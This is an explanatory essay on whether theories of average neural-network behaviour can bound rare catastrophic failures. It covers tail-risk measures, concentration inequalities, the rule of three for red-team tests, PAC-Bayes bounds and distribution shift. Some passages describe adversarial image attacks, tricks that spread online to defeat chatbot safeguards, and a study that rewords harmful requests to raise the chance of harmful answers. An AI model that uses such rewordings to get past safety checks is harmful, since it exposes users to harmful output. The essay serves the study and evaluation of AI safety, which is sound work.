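# Can a Theory of Average Behaviour in Deep Learning Bound Rare Catastrophic Failures?

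## What average-case predictions and worst-case guarantees say

Deep learning theory tries to explain and predict mathematically what neural networks do, the programs behind chatbots, image generators and driverless cars. Most of it deals with averages, such as a network's error on typical data or the course of a typical training run. People who worry about catastrophic AI accidents are concerned with the one input in a million, or in a billion, on which a normally reliable system does serious harm. Researchers disagree about whether a theory of averages can help rule out such failures, partly because "average", "worst case" and "guarantee" can each refer to several different claims.

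### Networks, losses and averages

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. *Transgressing the boundaries* (Hartmann and Richter, 2023), a review of the mathematics of deep learning and its weak points, describes the basic kind as a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of parameters, adds a list of further parameters, and applies a fixed function such as max(0, x). Training changes the parameters a little at a time to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far an output is from the right answer.

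What training reduces directly is the average loss on the training examples. Users care about inputs that the network has never met, so theorists suppose that inputs and their right answers come from some probability distribution, and they define the *expected loss* as the average over all of it:

L(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Here f is the network, X a random input, Y the right answer for that input, ℓ the loss, and E the average. Nobody can write down the distribution of real prescriptions or roads, so people estimate L from examples kept out of training. Hartmann and Richter note that the formula assumes the distribution stays the same after training.

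Suppose a hospital uses a network to read doses off handwritten prescriptions, and the loss is the size of the error in milligrams. On 90% of prescriptions the network is exactly right. On 9.9% it is off by 1 mg, which for this drug does no harm. On the remaining 0.1% it misplaces a decimal point and is off by 100 mg. The expected loss is low, at 0.9 × 0 + 0.099 × 1 + 0.001 × 100 = 0.199 mg. A network that was off by 0.199 mg on every prescription would have the same expected loss but would never hurt anyone.

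An average also leaves out where the errors occur. Zhou, Casares and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable artificial intelligence*, describe six hypothetical self-driving systems that all score 62.5% on average across roads that vary in how winding and how foggy they are. For one system, a simple rule based on the bends predicts success quite well. For another, the rule can be based on fog, and for two more it needs both. The last two seem to need a much more complicated rule, if their failures have any pattern at all. A passenger would be much safer in a car whose bad conditions are known, but the 62.5% average doesn't help in choosing one.

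### From the mean to every input

Some claims about a network are stronger than a claim about its mean error. The table applies five kinds of claim to the prescription reader, ordered roughly from weak to strong.

| Kind of claim | For the prescription reader |
|---|---|
| Mean | The average error is 0.199 mg |
| High-probability statement | With probability 99.9%, the error is at most 1 mg |
| Tail average | The worst 1% of errors average 10.9 mg |
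| Failure probability | The chance of an error above 10 mg is 1 in 1,000 |
| Bound for every input | No error exceeds 100 mg |

A high-probability statement gives a threshold and how often the loss stays under it. Statisticians call the threshold a quantile, and people in finance call it value-at-risk. The statement puts no limit on the loss in the remaining cases, so the line in the table would still be true if the decimal-point errors were 100,000 mg.

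The tail average repairs this by averaging the cases that the quantile leaves out. Its usual name is *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR. Out of 10,000 prescriptions, the worst 1% are 100 prescriptions, ten of them wrong by 100 mg and ninety by 1 mg, and 1,090 divided by 100 is 10.9. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) gives the general formula, for a cost c and a level β close to 1:

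CVaR = the minimum over η of { η + E[max(0, c − η)] / (1 − β) }

The minimizing η is the β-quantile. In the example with β = 0.99, η is 1 mg and the average excess over η is 0.001 × 99 = 0.099 mg, so the formula gives 1 + 0.099/0.01 = 10.9 mg, as before.

*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) writes the mean, quantiles and CVaR as weighted averages of quantiles. The mean weights every quantile equally, while CVaR puts all its weight on those above β. The paper favours tail measures because most text from a language model is normal, so the harm shows up only in the tail and an ordinary average can miss it. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, go further and prove that their procedure holds the CVaR to a chosen target in the long run, even when the data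 drift or an opponent picks them. They test it on toxic output from language models, among other things. Their guarantee covers bad cases, but only on average, and on a bounded score such as toxicity, one dreadful reply among millions hardly changes that average.

A failure probability measures how often a system crosses a line, regardless of how bad the result is. The version that matters most for AI safety comes from *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, published by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group. The paper is motivated by the fact that training for average performance can fail to control rare harmful events. It defines the failure probability of a model M as the probability that a *catastrophe detector* C, a function that labels outputs as catastrophic or not, flags M(x) when the input x is drawn from a distribution D. This definition is precise, but somebody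 has to supply C, and the Alignment Research Center says that nobody currently knows how to build a detector with the necessary properties. Somebody also has to choose D, which could be ordinary user traffic or the inputs that a *red team*, a group hired to provoke failures, tends to produce, and the same model will have very different failure probabilities under the two.

The bound in the last row of the table involves no probability. It holds for every input in a stated set, however rare the input is and whoever chooses it. Such sets are often small. A common one contains every image that differs from a given photograph by less than some tiny amount per pixel. *Probabilistic robustness* slightly relaxes the requirement that the bound hold for every input. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) allows a random small change to an input to cause an error with probability at most ρ, and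 the requirement gets stricter as ρ shrinks towards zero.

The ranking from weak to strong is loose because the strength of a claim depends heavily on the number in it. A failure probability of 1 in 1,000 is a much weaker assurance than a tail average close to zero.

### What the average runs over

The averages so far have been over inputs. A language model's replies also vary by chance, because the model usually picks each word at random from a weighted list, so the same prompt can get a harmless reply one time and a harmful one the next. The standard formula for the weights gives every possible word a nonzero probability. Unless something cuts off the unlikely words or filters the replies, the claim that a model never produces a particular sentence is false, and the most anyone can prove is that the sentence's probability is tiny.

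Chance also affects which network training produces. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), who argue for a physics-like theory of training in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list the parts of a deep learning system as an architecture, a dataset drawn from some distribution, an objective, and a rule for updating the weights from a random starting point. The usual training method also processes the data in randomly chosen batches. Hartmann and Richter therefore treat a trained network as one random draw from the distribution of networks that the same setup could have produced.

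A theory can be right about the typical network a training recipe produces and still be wrong about the one a company ships. For example, 999 of 1,000 training runs of one recipe might produce a network that never fails, while the other run produces one that fails on one input in ten. The failure rate averaged over runs and inputs is then 1 in 10,000, but none of the networks fails at that rate. A developer who trains a single network has a 99.9% chance of getting one that never fails and a 0.1% chance of getting the faulty one, which would then go to every customer. Ordinary testing would expose a network that fails one time in ten, but would be much less likely to expose one that fails one time in ten million.

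Some evidence suggests that separately trained networks turn out alike. Simon and colleagues describe image generators with different architectures that make nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. If that similarity held for every input, the typical network and the deployed one would be practically the same. But the comparison covers typical pictures, and two networks could match on all of those and still give different outputs for an input that neither has been given before.

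### Two meanings of "worst case"

In classical learning theory, "worst case" refers to data distributions and to *hypotheses*, the candidate functions a learner might choose. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022) gives a typical result for a class of functions with limited VC dimension, which is roughly the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Given enough samples, with probability at least 1 − δ, all functions in the class simultaneously have an average loss on the sample within ε of their expected loss. The number of samples needed grows with the VC dimension and with 1/ε².

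This bound is worst-case in a strong sense, since it holds for every distribution and for whichever function in the class training happens to pick. But it bounds only the gap between two averages, so the prescription reader could satisfy the theorem and still misplace one decimal point in a thousand. A small gap also doesn't mean a small loss, because a function can do equally badly on the sample and on everything else. The theorem could hardly guarantee a small loss for every distribution because, as Hartmann and Richter recall, no learning algorithm works well for all of them.

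Safety researchers usually use "worst case" differently, to mean the worst input to a particular trained network. The best-known examples are adversarial attacks, in which someone computes a barely visible change to an image that makes a classifier mislabel it. Hartmann and Richter do this to a portrait of Thomas Bayes, the eighteenth-century clergyman and mathematician. An off-the-shelf classifier labels the original "cloak", with a score of 67.30%, which is reasonable given his clothing. After a change that the eye cannot detect, it labels the portrait "mosque", with a score of 97.48%.

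One defence is to train against such attacks, by choosing the weights θ that solve

minimise over θ: E[ the maximum over δ in Δ of ℓ(f_θ(X + δ), Y) ]

where Δ is the set of allowed small changes. The maximum stands for an attacker who picks the worst change to each input. The E outside it is still an average over inputs, so even this objective tolerates a few inputs with terrible results if the others do well. Results about ordinary expected loss do not carry over to it automatically either. Very large networks often keep improving on new data after they have fitted their training data exactly. Hartmann and Richter cite experiments in which networks trained to resist attacks got slightly worse instead.

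Simon and colleagues hope for a theory that favours accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds. They are mostly contrasting it with classical learning theory, whose guarantees were too loose to explain why neural networks perform as well as they do. Those guarantees never covered the worst input to a particular network, so abandoning them would do little harm to safety, but it would still leave that input without a guarantee.

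### Prediction, explanation and control

Prediction means saying in advance whether, where or how often a system will fail. Explanation means identifying what causes its behaviour. Control means acting on the system or the environment it runs in so that harm stays bounded, whether or not anyone understands the system.

It can be possible to predict failures, explain them or limit their damage without being able to do the other two. A city's water company, for example, may use records of past winters to forecast quite accurately how many pipes will burst next January, without knowing what is wrong with any of them or being able to prevent the bursts. When a crew digs up a burst pipe, a metallurgist may find the patch of corrosion that caused it, but nobody could have predicted the day, and the street has already flooded. A valve that closes when the flow suddenly jumps will limit the damage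 from a burst that no one foresaw or has explained.

Zhou and colleagues think researchers should aim for prediction. If a delivery robot loses a parcel, they care less about whether someone can explain the loss afterwards than about whether someone could have predicted it. They also say that a predictable system need not be a good one. For example, if a program sorts complaints into five departments and always picks a wrong one, its accuracy is zero, but anyone can predict perfectly whether its next answer will be right. Engineers have often built machines before they could explain how they worked. Simon and colleagues give the examples of steam engines, which came before thermodynamics, and aeroplanes, whose builders worked largely by trial and error before there was much aerodynamic theory.

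It is less clear whether control can do without prediction. Zhou and colleagues think it cannot, at least where a person does the controlling. They define control as the ability to stop a system, reject its decisions and correct its behaviour at any time. A driver who cannot tell early enough that conditions are turning bad will take the wheel too late. This argument seems right for drivers but is less persuasive for valves, which need no warning, though someone still had to estimate the largest flow the valve would ever have to stop.

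### Failures at scale

Rare failures matter so much because people use AI systems so often. If each of n uses fails with probability ε, the expected number of failures is nε. When ε is one in a million, we expect one failure in a million uses and a thousand in a billion. When ε is one in a billion, a million uses will most likely produce no failures, and a billion will produce one on average.

The expected number of failures, nε, is the same whether or not failures are correlated, but the chance of at least one failure depends on the correlation. If uses are independent, that chance is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, or about 1 − e^(−nε), which is 63% when nε equals 1. If failures share a cause, they cluster. For example, a trick for getting round a model's safeguards might go unnoticed for months, then spread online and work thousands of times in an afternoon. Clustered failures could have the same long-run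 average as independent ones but would be much harder to anticipate.

A billion uses is less than a day's traffic for the largest chatbot. By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to the United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. That August, OpenAI put the figure above three billion, as Samaa TV's *ChatGPT hits 700m weekly users over 4x from last year* reported. Today's number is probably much higher. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives 1.2 billion weekly users, up from about 700 million in August 2025, and at the August rate per user they would send about five billion messages a day. People also tend to send more messages the longer they use ChatGPT. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than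 at the start.

A chatbot that handles three billion messages a day would fail about 3,000 times a day if the probability of failure per message were one in a million. At one in a billion, it would fail about three times a day, or 1,100 times a year. Most chatbot failures are trivial, and these rates may be acceptable for them. For a failure that must never happen, suppose we want a 99% chance of getting through one year without any. If messages fail independently, the probability of failure per message would have to be about one in a hundred trillion.

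## What a known average implies about rare failures

A small average loss limits how often large losses can happen, but only weakly. To get a much tighter limit, we need to know something else about the loss or the network. People who disagree about how to make AI safe still accept the mathematics, most of which is short enough to check by hand.

### Markov's inequality

Let L be the loss on a random input, and assume that it is never negative. Choose a threshold t above zero. Now replace the loss with t wherever it is at least t, and with zero everywhere else. This doesn't raise the loss on any input, so it can't raise the average. The new average is t × P(L ≥ t), which gives *Markov's inequality*:

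P(L ≥ t) ≤ E[L] / t

The imaginary prescription reader had an average error of 0.199 mg. By Markov's inequality, it can be wrong by 100 mg or more on at most 0.199% of prescriptions. The true figure was 0.1%.

If a system has a mean loss of 0.01 and a failure has a loss of 1, the inequality allows a failure probability of up to 1%, or ten million failures in a billion uses. No tighter bound is possible without further information, because a system that fails on 1% of inputs and has zero loss on the rest has a mean loss of exactly 0.01. A bound of one failure in a billion would require a mean loss of one billionth. Small, harmless errors also count towards the mean, so the system would have to be almost free of those too.

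### Why rare failures hardly change the loss

The loss for a language model is usually the *log-loss*, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. Its unit is the nat. A model that gave the right word a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats on that word.

Suppose that once in a billion words, a model gives the right word a probability about 485 million times too low, which adds 20 nats to the loss on that word. These errors raise the mean loss by only 10⁻⁹ × 20 = 2 × 10⁻⁸ nats.

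No one could detect such a small rise. If the loss varies from word to word with a standard deviation of 1 nat, and the words are independent, it would take 2.5 quadrillion words to bring the standard error of the mean down to the size of the rise, 2 × 10⁻⁸ nats. Researchers predict the loss of large models with scaling laws, which are curves fitted to the losses of smaller models. A scaling law that was right to within a thousandth of a nat could still be off by 50,000 times the rise.

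Log-loss also measures how well a model predicts text, not how safely it writes. Suppose a model gives a probability of one in a million to starting a harmful reply, and scales down its other probabilities to compensate. Its loss on the first word of a harmless reply rises by −ln(1 − 10⁻⁶), or about a millionth of a nat. Yet at that rate, a widely used chatbot would write thousands of harmful replies a day.

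A dangerous system can even look better in testing than a safe one with the same expected loss. Imagine that system A loses exactly 0.01 on every use, while system B loses 0.009 on every use, plus a further 1,000,000 on one use in a billion. The disaster adds 10⁻⁹ × 1,000,000 = 0.001 to B's mean, so both systems have an expected loss of 0.01. If we test each a million times, A will average 0.01. B has a 99.9% chance of avoiding the disaster, in which case it will average 0.009 and anyone choosing by the test results will pick it. Researchers have also found real networks with nearly equal losses that behave very differently on unusual inputs.

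### What else would make an average informative

One remedy is to assign each catastrophe a loss that reflects its actual harm. If an ordinary error has a loss of about 1 and every catastrophe has a loss of at least a billion, then by Markov's inequality a mean loss of 0.01 limits the probability of catastrophe to one in a hundred billion. But the mean is hard to establish because, as with system B, much of it may come from events too rare to appear in a test. Training has the same problem, because a penalty for catastrophes changes the weights only if some catastrophes occur in training and something flags them. Scaling laws usually predict log-loss, which doesn't measure harm.

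Knowing how widely the loss varies also helps. If μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation, applying Markov's inequality to (L − μ)² gives *Chebyshev's inequality*:

P(|L − μ| ≥ kσ) ≤ 1/k²

The prescription reader's errors have a standard deviation of 3.17 mg, so by Chebyshev's inequality, errors of 100 mg can occur on at most 0.101% of prescriptions, which is very close to the true rate. The inequality is less useful for much rarer failures, because it gives a bound of one in a billion only for losses at least 31,623 standard deviations from the mean.

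Applying Markov's inequality to e^(sL) instead gives the *Chernoff bound*, which holds for every s above zero:

P(L ≥ t) ≤ E[e^(sL)] / e^(st)

The average in the numerator, called an exponential moment, gives exponentially more weight to larger losses. If it is no larger than it would be for a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation, choosing the best s gives P(L ≥ μ + kσ) ≤ e^(−k²/2). This bound falls to one in a billion at about 6.4 standard deviations above the mean.

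Researchers can estimate the variance of a large network's loss. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) report that this variance falls as language models get bigger. They use this to tighten a bound on the gap between training loss and expected loss, but the bound gives little information about the worst individual losses. An estimated variance can also miss rare events, just as an estimated mean can. The 20-nat error above adds only about 4 × 10⁻⁷ to the variance.

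The exponential moment is much more sensitive. With s = 1, the same error adds at least 10⁻⁹ × e²⁰, or 0.49. But a sample that doesn't contain the error will show none of this increase. So for large networks, a limit on the exponential moment is an assumption about the tail, which is what we wanted to find out about.

#### Smoothness

If the loss can't change abruptly from one input to the next, a large loss at one input implies fairly large losses nearby, and these do raise the average. Suppose the input is a single number spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the loss changes by at most K per unit of input. A loss of t somewhere then comes with a slope on at least one side. The area under the slope is at least that of a triangle with height t and base t/K, so the mean is at least t²/(2K), and

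t ≤ √(2K × mean loss)

With K = 1 and a mean loss of 0.01, no input has a loss above 0.14, so in this case the average gives a worst-case guarantee.

It works much less well for inputs made of many numbers. In 1,000 dimensions, a cube one tenth as wide as the whole space takes up only 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of its volume, so a high loss throughout that cube would have almost no effect on the mean. It is also hard to show that K is small for a deep network. If each of a hundred layers can at most double the distance between two inputs, the simplest bound on the whole network multiplies the layers' limits together, giving 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

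Measurements on language models give some reason to doubt that risk varies smoothly. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used a chatbot to reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the models being tested. They then estimated how likely several small models were to give a harmful answer. For a request about how to make a person feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate for Microsoft's Phi-4 was 5 × 10⁻¹². For the most dangerous rewording, it was 1.5 × 10⁻³, or 300 million times higher. For Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, rewording a question about spreading xenophobia raised the estimate from about one in eight million to 28%.

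These are the worst of 25 rewordings, and the smallest estimates are surely rough. But the rate went from almost zero to more than a quarter between two questions with practically the same meaning, which is strong evidence against assuming that similar prompts carry similar risks.

### How much a clean test record shows

Instead of inferring the failure probability from an average loss, developers can test for failures directly. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

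p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. This is the *rule of three*: after n clean trials, we can be 95% confident that the failure probability is below about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons for complications that their patients had not yet suffered.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to tests of AI models. If a model gives no harmful replies to the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%. With 2,100 prompts, the bound is 0.14%. A bound of one in a billion requires about three billion trials without a failure. A bound of one in a hundred trillion, the rate needed to make a year without failures likely, requires 300 trillion trials, or about 270 years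 of traffic at three billion messages a day.

People sometimes infer too much from a clean record. Kaur calculates that a model that gives a harmful reply to one prompt in 1,000 has a 59% chance of getting through all 520 prompts without a harmful reply. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies the exact version of the rule to many replies to one fixed prompt. At the paper's 99% confidence level, the bound after n clean replies is about 5.3/n, and it covers only that prompt. Rewording can matter a lot, so a low bound for one prompt gives little assurance about another.

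The rule also assumes independent trials, but test designers often write many variants of the same prompt. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants in each set and ρ is the correlation between their results. In Kaur's example, 25 variants with a correlation of 0.1 give a divisor of 3.4. With this rough correction, 520 prompts would count as about 153 independent ones, and the bound would rise from 0.57% to about 2%.

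Somebody or something also has to recognise the failures. If a catastrophe detector catches only half of them, n trials with no detected failures give a bound of 6/n instead of 3/n. No number of trials can bound the rate of a kind of catastrophe that the detector never catches.

Kaur allows that testing can still be useful. If a harm occurs in 1% of replies, 299 prompts are enough to bring the chance of missing it entirely below 5%. Skilled testers may also learn far more from each attempt than they would from a prompt on a fixed list. Suppose a team's attack succeeds 90% of the time against models with a certain weakness and 10% of the time against acceptable ones. A single failed attack is then as strong evidence that a model is acceptable as about 4,400 harmless replies are that its harm rate is one in 2,000 rather than one in 1,000. Kaur made up these success rates for illustration, and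 a real team would have to measure them on models already known to have or lack the weakness. Such models may be hard to find for a catastrophe that no model has ever caused.

### PAC and PAC-Bayes bounds

Learning theorists prove guarantees called PAC ("probably approximately correct") bounds, including the theorem about VC dimension. "Probably" refers to the random draw of the sample and "approximately correct" refers to the expected loss, so a PAC bound doesn't guarantee anything about the worst input.

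For years such bounds were useless for large networks, often allowing error rates above 100%. PAC-Bayes bounds do better because they take account of which network training produced. The theorist fixes a *prior* before seeing the data, which assigns a probability to every network that might result. The bound is tight if the trained network fits the sample well and had a fairly high prior probability. A common prior assigns higher probability to networks with short descriptions, so a network that compresses well has a tighter bound. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) describes meaningful bounds of this sort for models with billions of parameters.

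*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) applies these bounds to language models that label other models' replies as safe or unsafe. The researchers start from an existing judge and train only a small adjustment to it. Because the original judge was fixed in advance, only the adjustment counts towards the description length, and they can compress it to as little as 80 bits. If such a judge made no mistakes on 10,000 labelled examples, their formula would bound its error rate at 0.71%, with 95% confidence.

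If we set the loss to 1 for a catastrophe and 0 for everything else, the expected loss is the probability of a catastrophe, and a PAC-Bayes bound limits it. But even with an 80-bit adjustment and no mistakes, the formula of Lamb and colleagues requires about 79 billion labelled examples to reach a bound of one in a billion. That is about 26 times as many as the rule of three requires, because the PAC-Bayes bound has to hold for every judge that training might have produced, while the rule of three applies to one system fixed before the test.

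Assigning a very large loss to catastrophes doesn't solve this problem. The formula requires a loss between 0 and 1, so if a catastrophe has a loss of a billion, we first have to divide all losses by a billion. A bound of 0.71% on the rescaled loss then becomes a bound of 7.1 million on the original loss.

For log-loss, the result is even further from a limit on failures. Log-loss has no maximum, because a model can give the right word a probability arbitrarily close to zero, so theorists had to adapt the bounds. Finzi and colleagues bound the gap between the average training log-loss and its expected value. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends the approach to models that learn from automatically checked answers, and again bounds a gap between averages. These theorems are rigorous and help explain why large models do well on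 new data, but we still need Markov's inequality to get from an average log-loss to individual losses.

### When the inputs change

Everything so far assumes that a system's inputs in use come from the same distribution as its test inputs. Lamb and colleagues state that their guarantee covers replies from one model with fixed weights, a fixed system prompt and a fixed mix of user prompts, and that they would recompute it if any change altered the distribution.

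Let P be the distribution in testing, Q the distribution in use, and A the set of inputs that lead to failure. Suppose no input is more than M times as probable under Q as under P. Then adding up the probabilities of the inputs in A gives

Q(A) ≤ M × P(A)

so the failure probability grows at most M-fold. If P(A) is one in a billion and M is 100, failures occur at most once in ten million uses. Quantilizers, a proposed way of limiting what an AI system does, rely on the same inequality, with a designer who sets M in advance.

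Users are under no such limit. Suppose a string of characters that defeats a model's safeguards had a probability of 10⁻²⁰ in testing, then spreads online until one message in a million contains it. M is then at least 10¹⁴, and the bound is useless. If an input could never occur in testing but does occur in use, M is infinite. Kaur points out that without some assumption linking the two distributions, a test with no failures puts no limit on failures in use. Kaur also compared two popular sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. By two measures of similarity, the test prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. However, those messages came from ordinary use, and the test prompts may be much closer to what real attackers send.

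Theorists often measure the difference between distributions by the *KL divergence*, which is the average, over inputs in use, of ln(q/p). Here q and p are the probabilities of an input under Q and P. Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, prove a result that covers this case. Sorting inputs into just two groups, those in A and the rest, can't increase the divergence. If a = Q(A) and b = P(A), it follows that

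a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) ≤ KL

The terms a ln a + (1 − a) ln(1 − a) are never below −ln 2, and −(1 − a) ln(1 − b) is never negative. Dropping the second and replacing the first with −ln 2 leaves

Q(A) ≤ (KL + ln 2) / ln(1/P(A))

With P(A) = 10⁻⁹ and a divergence of 2 nats, the bound is (2 + 0.69)/20.7, or 13%. Solving the earlier inequality exactly gives 11.4%, so the simplification loosens the bound only slightly. A distribution Q that draws 11.4% of its inputs from the failure set and otherwise resembles P reaches this exact limit. A shift of 2 nats can therefore raise a system's failure rate from one in a billion to about one in nine.

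The KL divergence allows this because it is an average of logarithms. In the example, inputs in A are 114 million times as probable in use as in testing, but the logarithm of 114 million is only 18.5, and 11.4% of 18.5 is 2.1. The other inputs bring the total down to 2. The divergence would have to be below 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ nats to guarantee that a failure probability of one in a billion grows no more than tenfold. The Alignment Research Center ran into a similar problem when it considered using KL divergence to fit simplified models of what happens inside a network. A feature that matters only for lethal outputs might hardly affect the divergence, so the simplified model could leave it out.

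Other measures come between the KL divergence and a strict limit on the ratio. Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, use a family of divergences that give more weight to large ratios. One of their bounds is

Q(A) ≤ √(P(A) × R)

where R is the average of q/p itself, over inputs in use. If R is 10 and P(A) is one in a billion, failures occur at most once in 10,000 uses. That is much better than 13%, but it is still a possible 100,000-fold increase. To calculate R, a developer would have to know how probable each whole prompt is in testing and in use, including prompts that nobody has written yet.

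## The case for a science of typical behaviour

An average loss only weakly bounds rare failures, yet some theorists expect a theory of averages to make AI safer. Simon and colleagues make the fullest case for such a theory, which they call *learning mechanics*, after branches of physics such as statistical mechanics. They want it to start from first principles and make numerical predictions that simple experiments can check, and they hope it will eventually provide "rigorous foundations for AI safety work".

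They give five kinds of evidence that such a theory is emerging:

- Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. For example, a deep network whose layers only multiply and add learns the strongest patterns in its data first.
- Networks often become easier to analyse as their size goes to infinity. In an interview with Imbue, an AI company that funds this research, Simon compares them to a gas, which is easier to describe with 10²⁰ molecules than with 100.
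- Some measurements follow simple laws. When people train a network on all its data at once, the sharpest curvature of the loss rises to about 2/η and stays there, where η is the learning rate, the setting that controls the size of each training step.
- Theorists have worked out how to choose some *hyperparameters*, the settings, such as the learning rate, that people fix before training.
- Networks with different designs and different data often turn out alike.

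All of this concerns training runs and summary statistics. Simon and colleagues say that the theory "will not and should not aim to describe everything", because a fully detailed description would be as complicated as the network itself.

### Why theorists turned to averages

Learning theorists used to rely mostly on *uniform convergence*, which bounds the gap between training error and expected error for every function in a class at once, as the theorem about VC dimension does. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) showed how poorly this approach can work for neural networks. They trained five-layer networks to recognise handwritten digits, using m training examples. The test error fell roughly as m^(−0.43), but two leading bounds on the gap grew at least as fast as m^0.68. At those rates, ten times as many examples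 would cut the error by 63% and raise the bounds almost fivefold. The networks learned from one example at a time, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches.

Nagarajan and Kolter also built cases in which no bound of this kind can work. In one, a network has to tell whether a point in 1,000 dimensions lies on a sphere of radius 1 or on a sphere of radius 1.1. The trained network made few mistakes on new random points. The researchers then moved each training point straight across to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network got all of these points wrong, even when there were about 60,000 of them. As a set, the moved points have the same distribution as a fresh random sample. A bound that holds for almost every sample and every network training might produce therefore has to cover this network's errors on the moved points, which makes it too loose to be useful.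 The result doesn't rule out useful bounds for networks trained with explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights.

The example also matters for safety, because a network with a low average error failed on 60,000 inputs that anyone with the training data could find. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that large networks generally learn a rule that is simple overall but has tiny irregularities in places that random inputs almost never reach. An average-case theory can ignore these irregularities, which helps it succeed where uniform convergence fails, but anyone worried about rare failures has to account for them.

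### Predicting the error of a wide network

One of the clearest successes of the average-case approach is a formula for the expected test error of *kernel ridge regression*. This method predicts the answer for a new input from the answers for n training inputs, using a function called the *kernel* to measure how similar two inputs are. A setting δ, called the *ridge*, keeps the method from fitting the training data too closely. The method matters for deep learning because some neural networks behave exactly like it in the limit of infinite width, where each weight hardly moves during training.

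*The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple derivation of the formula. Every kernel has a set of basic patterns φᵢ, called eigenfunctions, and each pattern has an eigenvalue λᵢ that measures how strongly the kernel favours it. If the inputs are points on a circle, the patterns are usually waves, and slow waves tend to have larger eigenvalues than rapid ones. The target, the function the method should learn, is a sum of these patterns with coefficients vᵢ. Pattern i contributes vᵢ² to the target's mean square, which I will call its variance.

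The first step is to find the *effective regularisation* κ, the positive number that solves

n = Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) + δ/κ

It falls as the number of training examples rises. Each pattern then has a *learnability* between 0 and 1:

ℒᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ)

On average, the method learns a fraction ℒᵢ of the coefficient vᵢ. If the training answers contain random noise with variance σ², the expected test error is

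E₀ × (Σ (1 − ℒᵢ)² vᵢ² + σ²), where E₀ = n/(n − Σ ℒᵢ²)

This is the squared error averaged over inputs and over training sets. E₀ is always above 1 and measures how much the method overfits noise.

Simon, Dickens and colleagues prove that the learnabilities add up to exactly n when the ridge is zero, and to less than n otherwise. The patterns therefore share a limited total, which each new example raises by at most one. The formula for the error has no such proof and relies on the assumption that replacing the kernel's features with independent Gaussian variables leaves the error unchanged. Experiments support this assumption for the mean error, but Gaussian variables have thin tails, so it could easily be wrong for rare inputs.

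#### A small component that stays unlearned

Suppose a kernel has 100 easy patterns, each with an eigenvalue of 99, and 10,000 hard ones, each with an eigenvalue of 1/99. We train on 200 noiseless examples and set the ridge to 1. Then κ is 1, because each easy pattern has a learnability of 0.99, each hard one has a learnability of 0.01, and 99 + 100 + 1 = 200. E₀ is 1.98.

If the target has a variance of 1, all in the easy patterns, the expected error is 1.98 × 0.01² = 0.000198. Suppose the target also has a component with a variance of one billionth in one of the hard patterns. The method learns only 1% of this component, so the expected error rises by 1.98 × 0.99² × 10⁻⁹, or about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Nobody would notice this increase in a test, because it is only one part in 100,000 of the original error.

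A rule that matters only on rare inputs also has a tiny variance. If it changes the right answer by 1 on one input in a billion, the change has a mean square of one billionth, however much harm an error on that input would do. Learnability depends on the kernel, the ridge, the distribution of inputs and the number of examples, not on harm. In this example, about 10,000 training examples would raise the learnability of the hard patterns to 0.9, however much the component mattered.

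The formula can still be useful for safety, because it gives the learnability of each pattern as well as the total error. A developer who knew which pattern mattered could calculate that 200 examples were too few to learn it. Simon, Dickens and colleagues suggest building simple problems in which a kernel method might learn either the desired function or a simpler, undesirable one, and using the theory to predict which it will learn. This would require specifying the undesirable function in advance.

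They also use the theory to show that some functions are practically impossible for such methods to learn. One is parity, which depends on whether the number of 1s in a string of bits is odd or even. With any kernel that treats all directions alike, learning parity on 31 bits to a squared error below 0.25 takes at least 537 million examples.

#### How well the formula matches real networks

Simon, Dickens and colleagues tested the predictions on networks with four hidden layers, each 500 units wide. The predicted learnabilities and errors agreed well with the measured ones in every case, on tasks using artificial data, handwritten digits and small photographs. In one experiment they varied the width, and the agreement held down to 20 units. They did not test larger datasets or more realistic kernels, although they cite other work in which similar equations did well on a harder set of photographs.

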